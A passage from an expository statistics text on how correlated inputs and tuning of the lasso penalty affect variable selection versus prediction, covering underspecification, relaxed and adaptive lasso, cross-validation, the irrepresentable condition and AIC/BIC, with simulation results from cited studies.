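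With several relevant inputs, the number of selections that predict almost equally well grows quickly. Suppose there are ten unrelated groups of five inputs, each containing one relevant input and four near-copies of it. Taking one input from each group gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible selections, only one of which contains all ten relevant inputs. If each relevant input has a coefficient of 0.3 and each near-copy has a correlation of 0.99 with it, each exchange raises the error by 0.0018. Because the groups are unrelated, these increases add up, and a selection with no relevant inputs has an error of 1.018, against 1.000 for the right one. It still explains 46% of the outcome's variance instead of 47%. Over a million of the selections contain no relevant inputs, and a random selection contains two of the ten on average. The total also leaves out selections that take more than one input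 from a group, which can predict just as well.

Real data contain smaller versions of this. Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025) describe four genes in a breast cancer dataset in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*. H3F3A and EIF5B have a correlation of 0.974, and IL1RN and IAPP have a correlation of 0.994. Taking one gene from each pair gives four interchangeable models, and the model with H3F3A and IL1RN shares no genes with the one using EIF5B and IAPP.

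Zhang and colleagues also give a limit on how far two such models can differ. They fit ordinary least squares to the same outcome with each selection and measure the squared distance between the two sets of fitted values as a share of the outcome's sum of squares. For selections of equal size, the largest possible share depends only on the inputs. With one input in each selection, it is 1 − ρ², or about 5% for the first pair of genes and 1% for the second. Measuring an outcome other than relapse in the same patients therefore wouldn't separate the genes much better.

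### Correlation can leave lasso predictions intact

Strong correlations between inputs need not damage a model's predictions, so we can't rely on a high validation error to reveal them. In *How Correlations Influence Lasso Prediction*, Hebiri and Lederer (2012) simulated 20 observations of 40 inputs, with the same correlation between every pair. Four of the inputs were relevant, each with a coefficient of 1. In each of 1,000 runs, they found the penalty strength that minimized the prediction error, measured as the total squared distance between the model's predictions and the noise-free outcomes. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9 to 0.99, the average minimum error fell from 3.17 to 2.37 to 1.77, and the best penalty fell from 3.60 to 1.58 to 0.69.

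When every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.99, a model that ignored all four relevant inputs and used only the average of the 36 irrelevant ones could explain 99.7% of the variance of the noise-free outcome.

In another simulation, Hebiri and Lederer started with 40 unrelated inputs and added 39 noisy copies of each, making 1,600 in total. Adding the copies did not significantly change the smallest achievable error, whether they were almost exact or had a correlation of about 0.995 with the original.

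They explain that smaller penalties are enough because the penalty has to outweigh the strongest chance association between the noise and any input, and correlated inputs give fewer chances for a strong one. A thousand unrelated inputs give a thousand chances, but a thousand near-copies of one input give hardly more than one. The classical upper limit on the lasso's prediction error is proportional to the penalty, so it shrinks too.

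The result has exceptions. With ten relevant inputs instead of four, the error was highest at the middle correlation of 0.9. With the noise tripled, the error was 6.16 at a correlation of 0.99 and 3.80 at zero, though Hebiri and Lederer could not explain the 3.80. They also chose each penalty using the true answer. They expected cross-validation to choose the penalty well in practice but did not test it.

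Two years later, with Dalalyan, they showed that moderate correlation can be worse for prediction than extreme correlation. In the dataset of matched pairs, the lasso's average squared prediction error, not counting the noise, is at least 1/(2√(2n)) in at least half of all samples, whatever the penalty. With 200 observations that lower bound is 0.025, while least squares on the correct pair has an average error of 0.01. The ratio of the first figure to the second grows with the sample size, because the least squares error shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the lasso's lower bound only in proportion to 1/√n.

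None of these experiments measured whether the lasso kept the right inputs. Hebiri and Lederer assume that correlations are "surely problematic" for selection. The lasso may keep one of several nearly identical inputs in one sample and a different one in the next. A low validation error therefore doesn't show that the inputs were easy to tell apart.

### What ordinary validation hides

In the error formula, Σ describes the data on which the model makes its predictions. Validation data from the same source as the training data have the same Σ, so an exchange that barely changes the error in training also barely changes it in validation. After deployment, Σ can change while the model's coefficients stay the same.

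Take the x₂ model with β = 1 and ρ = 0.95, which has a coefficient of 0.95 and a validation error of 1.0975. If the correlation between the two inputs falls to 0.5 and nothing else changes, its error becomes

1 + 1 + 0.95² − 2 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 1.9525

The x₁ model's error stays at 1. Predicting the average outcome for everybody gives an error of 2, so the x₂ model is now barely better than that, and below a correlation of 0.475 it is worse. Nearly all of the increase in error comes from the direction that moves weight between the inputs, because its eigenvalue, 1 − ρ, has risen from 0.05 to 0.5. A million more validation cases from the original source would only have confirmed the x₂ model's original error of 1.0975.

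Machine learning researchers call this problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) defines a pipeline, the full procedure for training and validating a model, as underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. The paper distinguishes this from a structural mismatch between the training data and the setting where the model is used. Lab B's failure was structural because it never measured gene A, whereas an analyst who measures both genes and ends up with gene B has an underspecified pipeline.

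In a linear model, enough data will separate the effects of two correlated inputs, unless the inputs are exact copies. But with 100 training cases and a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each least-squares coefficient is about 0.32, so estimates of 0.6 and 0.4 would be unsurprising when the true coefficients are 1 and 0.

The closest real case in D'Amour and colleagues' work comes from genetics. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so they form clusters of near-copies. The researchers built 1,000 linear risk scores, each using different representatives from the clusters. The scores were about equally accurate on British test data. On data from non-British people, their accuracy varied far more, and its rank correlation with accuracy on the British data was only 0.135. Accuracy on the British data was therefore almost no help in choosing a score for non-British people. D'Amour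 and colleagues also found that deep networks with equal test accuracy, trained identically except for the random seed, could behave quite differently on data unlike the training set.

Later work applied the idea to other fields. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), on models of financial time series, describes training on weakly informative data as a search in a "broad, shallow basin", where many settings give nearly the same error. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) compared near-optimal forecasting models. On most of its datasets, at almost every forecast point, at least two models' predictions differed by more than half of the best model's average scaled error.

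Near-equal models don't always disagree that much. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that the number of such models matters less than how far their predictions overlap, and that the problem can be much milder than a worst-case analysis suggests. The ten groups of near-copies are an example. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the predictions from a selection with all ten inputs wrong typically differ from those of the right selection by 0.13, which hardly matters to someone who only wants the predictions.

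Cases in which the correlated inputs differ are far more useful for identifying the relevant input than extra cases of the usual kind. D'Amour and colleagues argued for using such stress tests to decide which models to trust, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) works out the smallest test that can distinguish between two given candidates. In the two-input example, if x₁ and x₂ vary independently in the test data, the x₂ model's extra error is 1.9025, and the sample-size formula gives about 17 cases instead of 172. For the weak input with β = 0.2 and ρ = 0.99, it gives about 210 instead of 20,100. Such cases are hard to find or make. For genes, this usually requires an experiment that changes the activity of one gene without changing the other's.

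## Why tuning for the lowest error lets irrelevant inputs in

A proxy gets into a model because it is correlated with a relevant input. But when the analyst tunes the lasso's penalty strength λ for the lowest error, the lasso also tends to select irrelevant inputs that are uncorrelated with all the others. This happens even when the analyst knows every model's true error, so poor validation data are not the cause.

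### One penalty for two purposes

The lasso uses λ both to remove inputs and to shrink the coefficients of the inputs that stay. If the inputs have variance 1 and are uncorrelated in the sample, the lasso shrinks each least-squares coefficient toward zero by λ, stopping at zero. Least squares gives an irrelevant input some small coefficient by chance, and λ must be at least the size of that coefficient to remove the input. The same λ also shrinks every relevant coefficient.

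One example has 1,000 observations of 500 such inputs, with noise of variance 1. Ten of the inputs are relevant, each with a true coefficient of 1. The chance coefficients of the other 490 have a standard error of 0.032, and the largest is usually about 0.10. The table gives averages over many samples for three values of λ. The extra error is again the error above the noise variance. The last column gives the extra error of a refit, which is ordinary least squares fitted to the selected inputs alone.

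| λ | Relevant coefficients shrink to | Irrelevant inputs selected | Extra error of the lasso | Extra error after a refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.054 | 0.95 | 42 | 0.052 | 0.206 |
| 0.101 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.112 | 0.018 |
| 0.126 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.170 | 0.011 |

The lasso has its lowest error at λ = 0.054, where it selects 42 irrelevant inputs along with the ten relevant ones. The irrelevant inputs mostly have coefficients around 0.01, so together they account for only a quarter of the extra error. Raising λ to 0.101 removes nearly all of them but more than doubles the extra error, because all ten relevant coefficients are then too small by 0.10.

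Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression*, give the same explanation for any problem in which most inputs are irrelevant. Simulations in *Prediction Suboptimality of the Lasso in Sparse Linear Regression* (2026) show directly how shrinkage worsens prediction. A ridge-type correction to the lasso fit reduced its prediction loss in all 1,000 runs at every penalty tried, and the average reduction grew with the penalty.

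### One relevant input and one irrelevant input

Leng, Lin and Wahba (2006), in *A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection*, worked out how often tuning for the lowest error selects the right inputs. Their simplest case has two inputs with correlation ρ. The true coefficient is β > 0 for x₁ and zero for x₂. Least squares estimates them as β + δ₁ and δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the estimation errors. With two inputs, the lasso moves both estimates towards zero by the same amount γ until the smaller one reaches zero, even if the inputs are correlated. The analyst knows the true coefficients and picks the γ with the lowest true error.

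To select x₁ alone, γ must be at least |δ₂|. The coefficient of x₁ is then β + δ₁ − γ.

If δ₁ is at least as large as |δ₂|, setting γ = δ₁ removes x₂ and leaves x₁ with a coefficient of exactly β. The extra error is then zero, so no other γ gives a lower error.

If δ₁ is smaller than |δ₂|, the coefficient of x₁ is already too small by a = |δ₂| − δ₁ at the point where x₂ drops out. Now let the analyst lower γ by a small amount t. The coefficient of x₁ moves t closer to the truth, and x₂ returns with a coefficient of size t. By the error formula for two correlated inputs, the extra error changes from a² to

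a² − 2(1 ± ρ)(at − t²)

with a plus sign if the estimate for x₂ is positive and a minus sign if it is negative. For any t between 0 and a this is below a², so the model with the lowest error includes x₂. (If the noise is so large that the estimate for x₁ is no bigger than the one for x₂, selecting x₁ alone is either impossible or not the best choice.)

Suppose β is 1 and least squares gives 1.05 for x₁ and 0.15 for x₂. Removing x₂ requires a γ of 0.15, which also lowers the coefficient of x₁ to 0.90 and adds 0.010 to the error. A γ of 0.10 keeps x₂, with coefficients of 0.95 and 0.05, but adds only 0.005 if the inputs are uncorrelated and 0.0005 if their correlation is 0.9. If the estimates had been 1.20 and 0.15, a γ of 0.20 would have given the true coefficients, 1.00 and 0.

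So the tuned lasso selects correctly only when least squares overestimates the relevant coefficient by at least the absolute value of its estimate for the irrelevant one. This condition, δ₁ ≥ |δ₂|, holds exactly when δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 0 and δ₁ − δ₂ ≥ 0. The covariance of the sum and the difference is the variance of δ₁ minus the variance of δ₂, which is zero because the two variances are equal. With normal noise, the sum and the difference are jointly normal, so zero covariance makes them independent. Each is positive with probability 1/2, so both are positive with probability 1/4.

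This result does not depend on the sample size, because more data shrink both estimation errors in the same proportion and leave the comparison between them unchanged. It does not depend on the size of β either, or on the correlation, since the two variances are equal for any ρ strictly between −1 and 1. Even with a million observations and a strong effect, an analyst who minimizes the true error selects x₂ three times out of four.

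The criterion is strict, because a coefficient of 0.0001 on x₂ counts as a wrong selection just as 0.5 does. But someone who reads only the list of selected inputs can't tell the two apart either.

### More inputs and more data

When only one of d uncorrelated inputs is relevant, tuning for the lowest error selects that input alone with probability 1/(2d). For this to happen, the relevant input's estimation error must be the largest of the d errors in absolute value, which has probability 1/d, and must be an overestimate, which has probability 1/2. The overall probability is 5% with ten inputs and 0.5% with a hundred.

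Leng and colleagues also proved that with any number of relevant inputs, still uncorrelated, the probability of the right selection stays below a constant that is less than 1 and does not depend on the sample size. The argument above extends to this case when the relevant inputs have coefficients well above the noise. The right selection then requires the average overestimate of the relevant coefficients to be at least as large as the biggest chance coefficient. An average of several errors tends to be closer to zero than a single error, so extra relevant inputs make the right selection less likely. With two relevant and two irrelevant inputs, its probability is about 11%.

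Leng and colleagues simulated two models, one with true coefficients of 1 and 0 and the other with 3, 1.5, 0 and 0. The noise variance was 1, and the correlation between neighbouring inputs was 0, 0.5 or 0.9. For each model, they generated 100 datasets at every combination of correlation and sample size (40, 400 or 4,000 observations) and tuned the lasso for the lowest error. It selected exactly the right inputs in 16% to 27% of runs for the first model and 9% to 20% for the second, and did no better with 4,000 observations than with 40. Averaged over all nine settings, the rate for the first model was 23%, close to the theoretical 25%.

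The lasso still predicted well. Its extra error was 46% to 57% of that of ordinary least squares in the first model and 54% to 67% in the second.

The mistakes become nearly certain when the list of inputs is long. In *High-Dimensional Graphs and Variable Selection with the Lasso*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006) used the lasso to predict each variable in a large set from all the others, in order to find which were directly related. Their Proposition 1 takes variables that are all uncorrelated except for one pair, so the only relevant input for either variable in the pair is the other. The number of variables grows without limit as the sample grows, though no faster than some power of the sample size. If the penalty is chosen to minimize the expected error on a new observation, the probability of a wrong selection then tends to one. Their proof shows that many irrelevant variables are selected.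 It also shows that with a fixed number of variables, the probability of selecting an irrelevant one does not fall to zero, which agrees with the result of Leng and colleagues.

### When the extra inputs do no harm

Leng and colleagues object only to using prediction error alone to choose λ when the goal is to find the relevant inputs. They say their results are not a criticism of the lasso itself, which does well on prediction accuracy, "the gold standard" in most applications.

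Tuning for prediction tends to give irrelevant inputs nonzero coefficients but seldom drops relevant ones. Hesterberg and colleagues therefore suggest using the lasso as a filter. When the number of inputs is fixed and the sample is large, the selected set very probably contains every relevant input plus some irrelevant ones, and a second step can separate them. An analyst who narrows 500 candidates to 52, ten of them relevant, has made progress but would be wrong to treat all 52 as findings.

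### Larger penalties

A larger penalty λ can make the lasso's selection consistent. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that, under several conditions, the lasso selects exactly the relevant inputs with probability tending to one if λ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n as the sample size n grows. One condition rules out certain patterns of correlation that make the lasso fail with any such λ.

The chance coefficients of irrelevant inputs shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so a λ that shrinks more slowly eventually exceeds all of them. Because λ still tends to zero, it also eventually falls below any fixed relevant coefficient. Suppose there is one relevant and one irrelevant input, uncorrelated, with noise variance 1, and λ is 1/n^0.4. With 100 observations, λ is 1.6 standard errors of a coefficient, and the irrelevant input is selected 11% of the time. With 10,000 observations, λ is 2.5 standard errors,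 and the irrelevant input is selected 1.2% of the time. However, the prediction error beyond the noise is 3.5 times that of least squares on the right input at 100 observations, and 7.3 times at 10,000. Selection improves with more data while the predictions get worse relative to the best available, so an analyst tuning for error would not choose this λ.

Unlike rates of this kind, a formula derived by Meinshausen and Bühlmann gives a specific λ for a particular study. It limits the probability of linking two groups of variables that are actually unconnected. For 1,000 variables, 600 observations and a limit of 5%, it gives a λ of about 0.22 when every variable has variance 1. Their simulation with these numbers had 1,747 true links between variables. The lasso found 1,109 of them and only two false ones, so keeping false links rare meant missing more than a third of the true ones.

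Most analysts who want a stricter choice use simpler rules. One is the one-standard-error rule, and another is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). BIC scores each model by

n log(RSS/n) + k log n

where RSS is the sum of squared errors on the data used for fitting and k is the number of selected inputs. The analyst chooses the λ with the lowest score. The extended version, EBIC, commonly adds 2k log p, where p is the number of candidate inputs. With 120 observations and 80 candidates, each selected input must improve the first term by 4.8 to pay for itself under BIC and by 13.6 under EBIC. The older Akaike criterion (AIC) charges only 2 per input at any sample size, which suits prediction better and selection worse.

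*Modified Cross-Validation for Penalized High-Dimensional Linear Regression Models* (Yu and Feng, 2013) compared such rules on simulated data with 300 observations and 1,000 uncorrelated inputs. Six inputs were relevant, with coefficients between 2 and 4 in size, and the noise variance was 1. Every method in the paper's table found all six in each of the 100 runs.

| Method | Irrelevant inputs selected | Test error |
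|---|---|---|
| Lasso, tenfold cross-validation | 35.0 | 1.11 |
| Lasso, BIC | 4.5 | 1.17 |
| Lasso, EBIC | 1.4 | 1.22 |
| Relaxed lasso, tenfold cross-validation | 0.3 | 0.94 |
| Adaptive lasso, tenfold cross-validation | 0.0 | 0.94 |

(Errors below 1 are possible if the test data happened to contain slightly less noise than average.)

In the first three rows, the error rises as the number of irrelevant inputs falls, as expected from the shrinkage argument. Correlation made the default worse. When neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.7, cross-validation selected 57 irrelevant inputs, BIC 13 and EBIC 7.

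The relevant coefficients in this simulation were at least 30 times their standard errors, so even the strictest rule could not miss one. Han, Mylona and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments*, give a harder test. They simulated industrial experiments that screen 80 factors, five of which affect the outcome. The outcome also depended on products of factors, which the lasso model left out and which therefore acted as extra noise. With 120 experimental runs, the rules gave these averages:

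| Rule for λ | Strong effects: relevant found (of 5) | Strong effects: irrelevant selected | Weak effects: relevant found (of 5) | Weak effects: irrelevant selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cross-validation error | 5.0 | 13 | 4.4 | 11 |
| One-standard-error rule | 5.0 | 3 | 3.6 | 2 |
| BIC | 5.0 | 3 | 3.7 | 2 |
| EBIC | 4.8 | under 1 | 2.6 | under 1 |

When the effects are strong, the stricter rules remove most of the irrelevant factors and almost none of the relevant ones. When the effects are weak, each stricter rule also drops more relevant factors, and EBIC misses about half of them.

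Han and colleagues then used each shortlist in a second round of experiments to find the best settings. The shortlist with the lowest cross-validation error led to the best settings, although most of its factors were irrelevant. In the weak-effect case, its outcome fell short of the true optimum by 0.93 on average, compared with 1.36 for BIC, 1.48 for the one-standard-error rule and 2.07 for EBIC. Factors dropped in the first round could not be adjusted in the second. Choosing the lowest error may therefore be the right rule for someone who can easily check every shortlisted factor.

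BIC also needs more observations than inputs. With only 50 runs for the 80 factors, it selected about 50 of them. A model with as many inputs as observations fits the data almost perfectly, so RSS is close to zero and its logarithm is so negative that the penalty per input can't offset it.

### Refitting and reweighting

The two methods in the last rows of Yu and Feng's table have the lowest errors and select the fewest irrelevant inputs. They choose which inputs to keep separately from how much to shrink the coefficients, so an analyst no longer has to accept irrelevant inputs to avoid shrinking the relevant coefficients too much.

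To use the relaxed lasso, the analyst first runs the ordinary lasso at many values of λ and records which inputs it selects at each, then refits the coefficients for each set of selected inputs with a smaller penalty or none. In a common version, the final coefficients are a weighted average of the lasso coefficients and the least-squares coefficients on the same inputs, and the analyst chooses both λ and the weight by cross-validation. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) describes this version as a crucial benchmark for new methods.

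In the example with 500 inputs, the refit reverses which λ has the lower error. At a λ of 0.054, the 42 irrelevant inputs now get their full chance coefficients, and the extra error rises from 0.052 to 0.206. At 0.126, the refit restores the relevant coefficients to their proper size, and the extra error drops from 0.170 to 0.011. Minimizing the prediction error now picks the larger λ, which gives the clean selection. Hesterberg and colleagues report a conjecture that tuning the relaxed lasso for prediction leads to selection consistency in general. Yu and Feng's simulation supports it for strong effects. Refitting can't help if a relevant coefficient is about as small as the chance coefficients, because then no λ separates them.

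The adaptive lasso keeps a single fit but divides the penalty on each input by the size of a first estimate of its coefficient, sometimes raised to a power. In the two-input example, where the first estimates are 1.05 and 0.15, an adaptive penalty just large enough to remove x₂ lowers the coefficient of x₁ only to 1.03, while the ordinary lasso lowers it to 0.90.

Tuning the adaptive lasso for the lowest error can still conflict slightly with selecting the right inputs. If the first estimates had been 0.95 and 0.15, any shrinkage would have moved the coefficient of x₁ further from its true value of 1, and the adaptive lasso with the lowest true error would have kept x₂ with a coefficient of about 0.01. The theory behind the adaptive lasso's selection consistency assumes a penalty that changes with the sample size at a suitable rate, which is not the same as the penalty with the lowest error.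 Hesterberg and colleagues nevertheless report that tuning the adaptive lasso for prediction works well in practice.

That was true in Yu and Feng's simulation but not in Han and colleagues'. With 120 runs and strong effects, the cross-validated adaptive lasso selected about 22 factors and the ordinary lasso about 18, although only five were relevant. The difference may come from the first estimates, which were probably accurate in Yu and Feng's data, where the effects were very strong, and much noisier in Han and colleagues' experiment, which had unmodelled interactions. If an irrelevant input gets a large first estimate, the adaptive lasso penalises it less.

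### Validating on most of the data

The other remedy changes the cross-validation itself. Shao (1993), in *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation*, studied the choice between linear models fitted by least squares, without shrinkage. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits each model on all observations but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every observation. Shao proved that the probability of choosing the best model this way does not tend to one as the sample grows, but that it does if the share of the data held out tends to 100% and the number of observations left for fitting also keeps growing. Shao calls this a "somewhat shocking discovery" in the abstract, because it is the opposite of the usual advice.

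A model with exactly the right inputs and a model with one irrelevant input added are both correct, in that least squares gives the extra input a coefficient that approaches zero as the sample grows. The larger model predicts slightly worse because it has to estimate one more coefficient, which adds about σ²/m to its error when it is fitted to m observations. With leave-one-out, m is almost the whole sample, so this penalty is about as small as the advantage the extra input gets by chance from fitting noise. When m is much smaller than the sample, the penalty is much larger than that advantage.

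By a rough calculation for large samples, leave-one-out cross-validation chooses the larger model in about 16% of samples, however large they are. If the analyst instead averages over many random splits, the figure falls to about 8% when half the data is used for validation, 2.5% with three quarters, and 0.1% with nine tenths.

Shao's result concerns least-squares fits, so it does not solve the problem of the lasso's shrinkage. Yu and Feng corrected the cross-validation error for this shrinkage, which amounts to judging each selection by its least-squares refit. They also fitted on only 73 of the 300 observations and validated on the other 227, averaging over 50 random splits. In the simulation with uncorrelated inputs, ordinary tenfold cross-validation let in 35 irrelevant inputs on average. The correction alone reduced this to 0.4, and adding the large validation set reduced it to zero,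 so almost all of the improvement in this case came from correcting for the shrinkage.

Fitting on few observations can cause a method to miss relevant inputs. A simplified version of Yu and Feng's method did so when they reduced the number of observations for fitting to about 36. That version treats the inputs as uncorrelated. When every pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.5, it missed more than two of the six relevant inputs on average, even with 73 observations for fitting, while the exact version missed none.

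They also tried the simplified version on gene activity in the eyes of 120 rats, using 18,975 measurements to predict the activity of TRIM32, a gene linked to a hereditary disease that affects the retina. Tenfold cross-validation selected 60 inputs on average, and the modified version selected 18. Both had a prediction error of 0.01, though rounding to two decimals could hide a sizeable difference between errors this small. Nobody knows which of the genes are relevant.

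A large validation set is needed only when choosing between models that are both correct. Yang showed that in nonparametric regression, where the analyst doesn't assume a formula with a fixed number of coefficients, the fitting and validation parts can be similar in size if at least one competing method learns at the slower rate typical of such regressions. The difference between the methods is then large enough to detect.

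### A simulation with survival data

*Autotune* (Sadhukhan, Wilms and colleagues, 2025) reports that cross-validation is still the common way to tune the lasso. Stata offers BIC, the adaptive lasso and the one-standard-error rule, but doesn't use them by default. Medical researchers often use the lasso with the Cox model, which relates a patient's risk of an event, such as death or relapse, to a weighted sum of inputs. *Statistical Inference After Variable Selection in Cox Models* (Schemet and Friedrich-Welz, 2026) tested whether the choice of tuning rule matters for these models too.

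The first set of simulations had between 75 and 800 patients and 10, 20 or 50 inputs, which were either uncorrelated or had a correlation of 0.3 between neighbours. In some settings, follow-up ended before the event for 10% or 30% of the patients. A second set drew patients' characteristics from a large breast cancer study. Each setting had 1,000 runs. The tuning rules were the lowest cross-validation error, the one-standard-error rule, AIC, BIC, and a fixed penalty computed from a very large simulated dataset. The error measure was the integrated Brier score, which averages the squared difference between predicted survival probabilities and patients' actual outcomes over the follow-up period.

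Tuning by AIC or the lowest cross-validation error gave the best predictions most often. It also selected much larger models, and a markedly smaller share of the selected inputs truly affected survival, especially with 50 candidates. The one-standard-error rule and BIC selected considerably smaller models with a higher share of inputs that truly affected survival, and their predictions were only modestly worse. The choice of tuning rule therefore changed the quality of the selection much more than the prediction error. Correlation cannot explain much of that difference, since the correlations here were so low.

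The share of selected inputs that are truly active does not count the relevant inputs a rule misses, so strict rules score better on it. When Schemet and Friedrich-Welz then tested the selected coefficients for significance, the looser rules detected more of the real effects, but their false positive rate varied more.

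## Limits that better tuning does not remove

The stricter rules and two-step methods keep out many irrelevant inputs, but some problems remain. Under some patterns of correlation, the lasso can't reliably select the right inputs at any penalty. Any method that reliably finds the right inputs in large samples has a higher worst-case prediction error than the best achievable. And when observations are few and the relevant inputs are weak, the most accurate model may consist mostly of irrelevant inputs.

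### Correlations that defeat the lasso at every penalty

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, give an example with three inputs. The first two are independent, each with variance 1, and the outcome is 2x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise. The third input is irrelevant. It mixes the other two with some independent variation e, also of variance 1:

x₃ = (2/3)x₁ + (2/3)x₂ + (1/3)e

Its variance is 1 and its correlation with each of the others is 0.67, which few analysts would find alarming.

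With unlimited data, least squares gives the coefficients 2, 3 and 0. Now let the lasso minimise

mean squared error + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + |b₃|)

This is the earlier lasso formula multiplied by two, so λ is twice as large for the same fit. Suppose we give x₃ a coefficient of c and subtract (2/3)c from each of the other two coefficients. The predictions change by ce/3, which adds c²/9 to the error. The sum of the coefficients falls from 5 to 5 − c/3, which reduces the penalty by λc/3. However small λ is, the reduction in penalty exceeds the added error when c is small enough, because the added error is proportional to c². The total is smallest at c = 1.5λ. The lasso also shrinks the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ by a further λ/2 each, which doesn't change the coefficient of x₃.

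| λ | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | Coefficient of x₃ (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.85 | 2.85 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4/3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

The irrelevant input has a coefficient of 1.5λ until λ reaches 4/3, where x₁ drops out. It remains in the model after x₂ drops out too, until λ reaches 20/3 and the model is empty. No penalty selects x₁ and x₂ alone. This mistake is hard to detect from validation error, since the extra error at λ = 0.1 is only 0.0075.

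With a finite sample, noise sometimes lets the lasso select the correct features. In about half of large samples, the least-squares coefficient of x₃ is negative by chance, and a narrow range of small penalties then sets it to exactly zero. With 1,000 observations and noise variance 1, that range typically runs from about 0.006 to 0.04. In the other half of samples, no penalty gives the correct selection. More data narrows the range but doesn't change how often it exists, so no tuning rule can make the lasso select the correct features in more than about half of large samples.

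The problem disappears if x₁ has a coefficient of −2 instead of 2. Putting a weight c on x₃ then moves the coefficient of x₁ further from zero and that of x₂ closer to it. These changes cancel in the penalty, so the penalty rises by c, and the lasso leaves x₃ out at every λ.

### The irrepresentable condition

Zhao and Yu's irrepresentable condition is a general rule that covers both versions of the example. To check it, one predicts each irrelevant input from the relevant ones by least squares, multiplies each resulting coefficient by the sign (+1 or −1) of that relevant input's true coefficient, and adds up the products. The condition requires the absolute value of this sum to be below 1 for every irrelevant input. In the example, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 when both true coefficients are positive, and zero when their signs differ. The sizes of the true coefficients don't affect the sum,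 so stronger effects don't make the condition easier to meet.

Zhao and Yu proved that, for a fixed number of inputs, the lasso is selection-consistent with a λ that tends to zero more slowly than 1/√n if the sum stays below 1 by some fixed margin. If the condition fails, the probability that some λ gives the right inputs with the right signs does not tend to one. For normally distributed variables, the condition is essentially what Meinshausen and Bühlmann call neighbourhood stability. They proved that if at least one positive penalty gives the right selection with unlimited data, the sum cannot exceed 1. They also showed that the condition always holds when the direct links between variables form no loops. In the example, the links form a loop from the outcome to x₁, x₃, x₂ and back.

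High correlation alone doesn't violate the condition, which holds whenever only one input is relevant and no other input is an exact copy of it. It therefore holds when an analyst measures both gene A and gene B, with a sum of 0.99. But the margin is only 0.01, and the lasso would need roughly 3,000 patients to drop gene B reliably, even with a penalty large enough to halve gene A's coefficient. The condition also holds when every pair of inputs has the same positive correlation. In Hebiri and Lederer's simulation with four relevant inputs and a correlation of 0.99, the sum was 0.997.

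If the correlations can follow any pattern, they must be small to guarantee the condition. With q relevant inputs, it is enough for every correlation to be below 1/(2q − 1) in absolute value, by a fixed margin. For ten relevant inputs the bound is 0.053, which is hard to meet outside a designed experiment.

To see how often the condition holds, Zhao and Yu drew 1,000 random correlation matrices for each of many problem sizes. With 32 inputs, the condition held in 83% of the matrices when four inputs were relevant and in 22% when eight were. With 256 inputs, it held in 19.5% when 32 were relevant and in none when 64 were. The condition may be harder to meet in random matrices than in real data, so these percentages don't estimate how often it holds in practice, but it did become harder to meet as the number of inputs grew.

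Zhao and Yu also used a simulation to test whether the condition matters in a sample of ordinary size. They generated 100 sets of inputs, each with 100 observations of 32 inputs, five of them relevant. Of these sets, 67 violated the condition. For each set they drew the noise 1,000 times and checked whether any penalty gave the right selection. The noise was very weak, so the task should have been easy. When the sum was below about 0.8, some penalty almost always worked. When it was above about 1.3, success was unlikely.

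An analyst can't simply check the condition before trusting a selection, because the sum depends on which inputs are relevant and on the signs of their coefficients.

### Other methods can succeed where the lasso fails

This limit is specific to the lasso. Zhao and Yu trace it to the lasso's continued shrinking of coefficients that are clearly not zero, which lets irrelevant inputs correlated with the relevant ones make up for the lost signal. Methods that avoid this can be consistent on the same data. With fewer inputs than observations, an analyst can fit least squares and drop every coefficient below a threshold that shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. Zhao and Yu found that this did as well as the lasso in large samples and worse in small ones. Applying BIC to every possible subset is also consistent when the number of inputs is fixed, but it soon takes too long to compute as inputs are added.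 Running the lasso first and then searching all subsets of its shortlist worked in their simulations.

Zhang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *A Unified Descriptive-Complexity Framework for Model Selection under Correlated Designs*, extend the subset approach to long lists of inputs. They score each subset by its sum of squared errors, plus a penalty for each input and a penalty for the length of a code that identifies the subset. When there are very many subsets, some can fit well by chance. The code penalty guards against choosing these, because most subsets need longer codes as the number of subsets grows. Zhang, Liu and Yang prove that the score is selection-consistent even with strongly correlated inputs, provided that every subset lacking a relevant input fits the noise-free outcome worse by a sufficient amount. The two penalties rule out subsets that contain all the relevant inputs and some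 extra ones. In an illustrative run with 200 observations of 1,000 inputs, 20 of them relevant and with correlations of 0.9, their method recovered the relevant inputs better than the lasso did but took more computing time.

The proviso again depends on how much the error rises when one input replaces another. With 200 patients, replacing gene A with gene B raises the noise-free sum of squared errors by only about four times the noise variance. In about one sample in six, chance will make gene B fit better than gene A, regardless of the method used to compare them.

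### AIC and BIC

Even with uncorrelated inputs, there is a conflict between finding the right model and predicting well, and AIC and BIC are on opposite sides of it. Their general forms, for a model with k coefficients, are:

AIC = −2 log L + 2k

BIC = −2 log L + k log n

L is the likelihood, the probability (or probability density) of the observed data under the model with its best-fitting coefficients. For a linear model with normal noise, −2 log L equals n log(RSS/n) plus a constant, which gives the formula in the previous section. Akaike derived AIC in 1973 to estimate how well a model will predict new data. Schwarz derived BIC in 1978 to approximate the probability of the model given the data.

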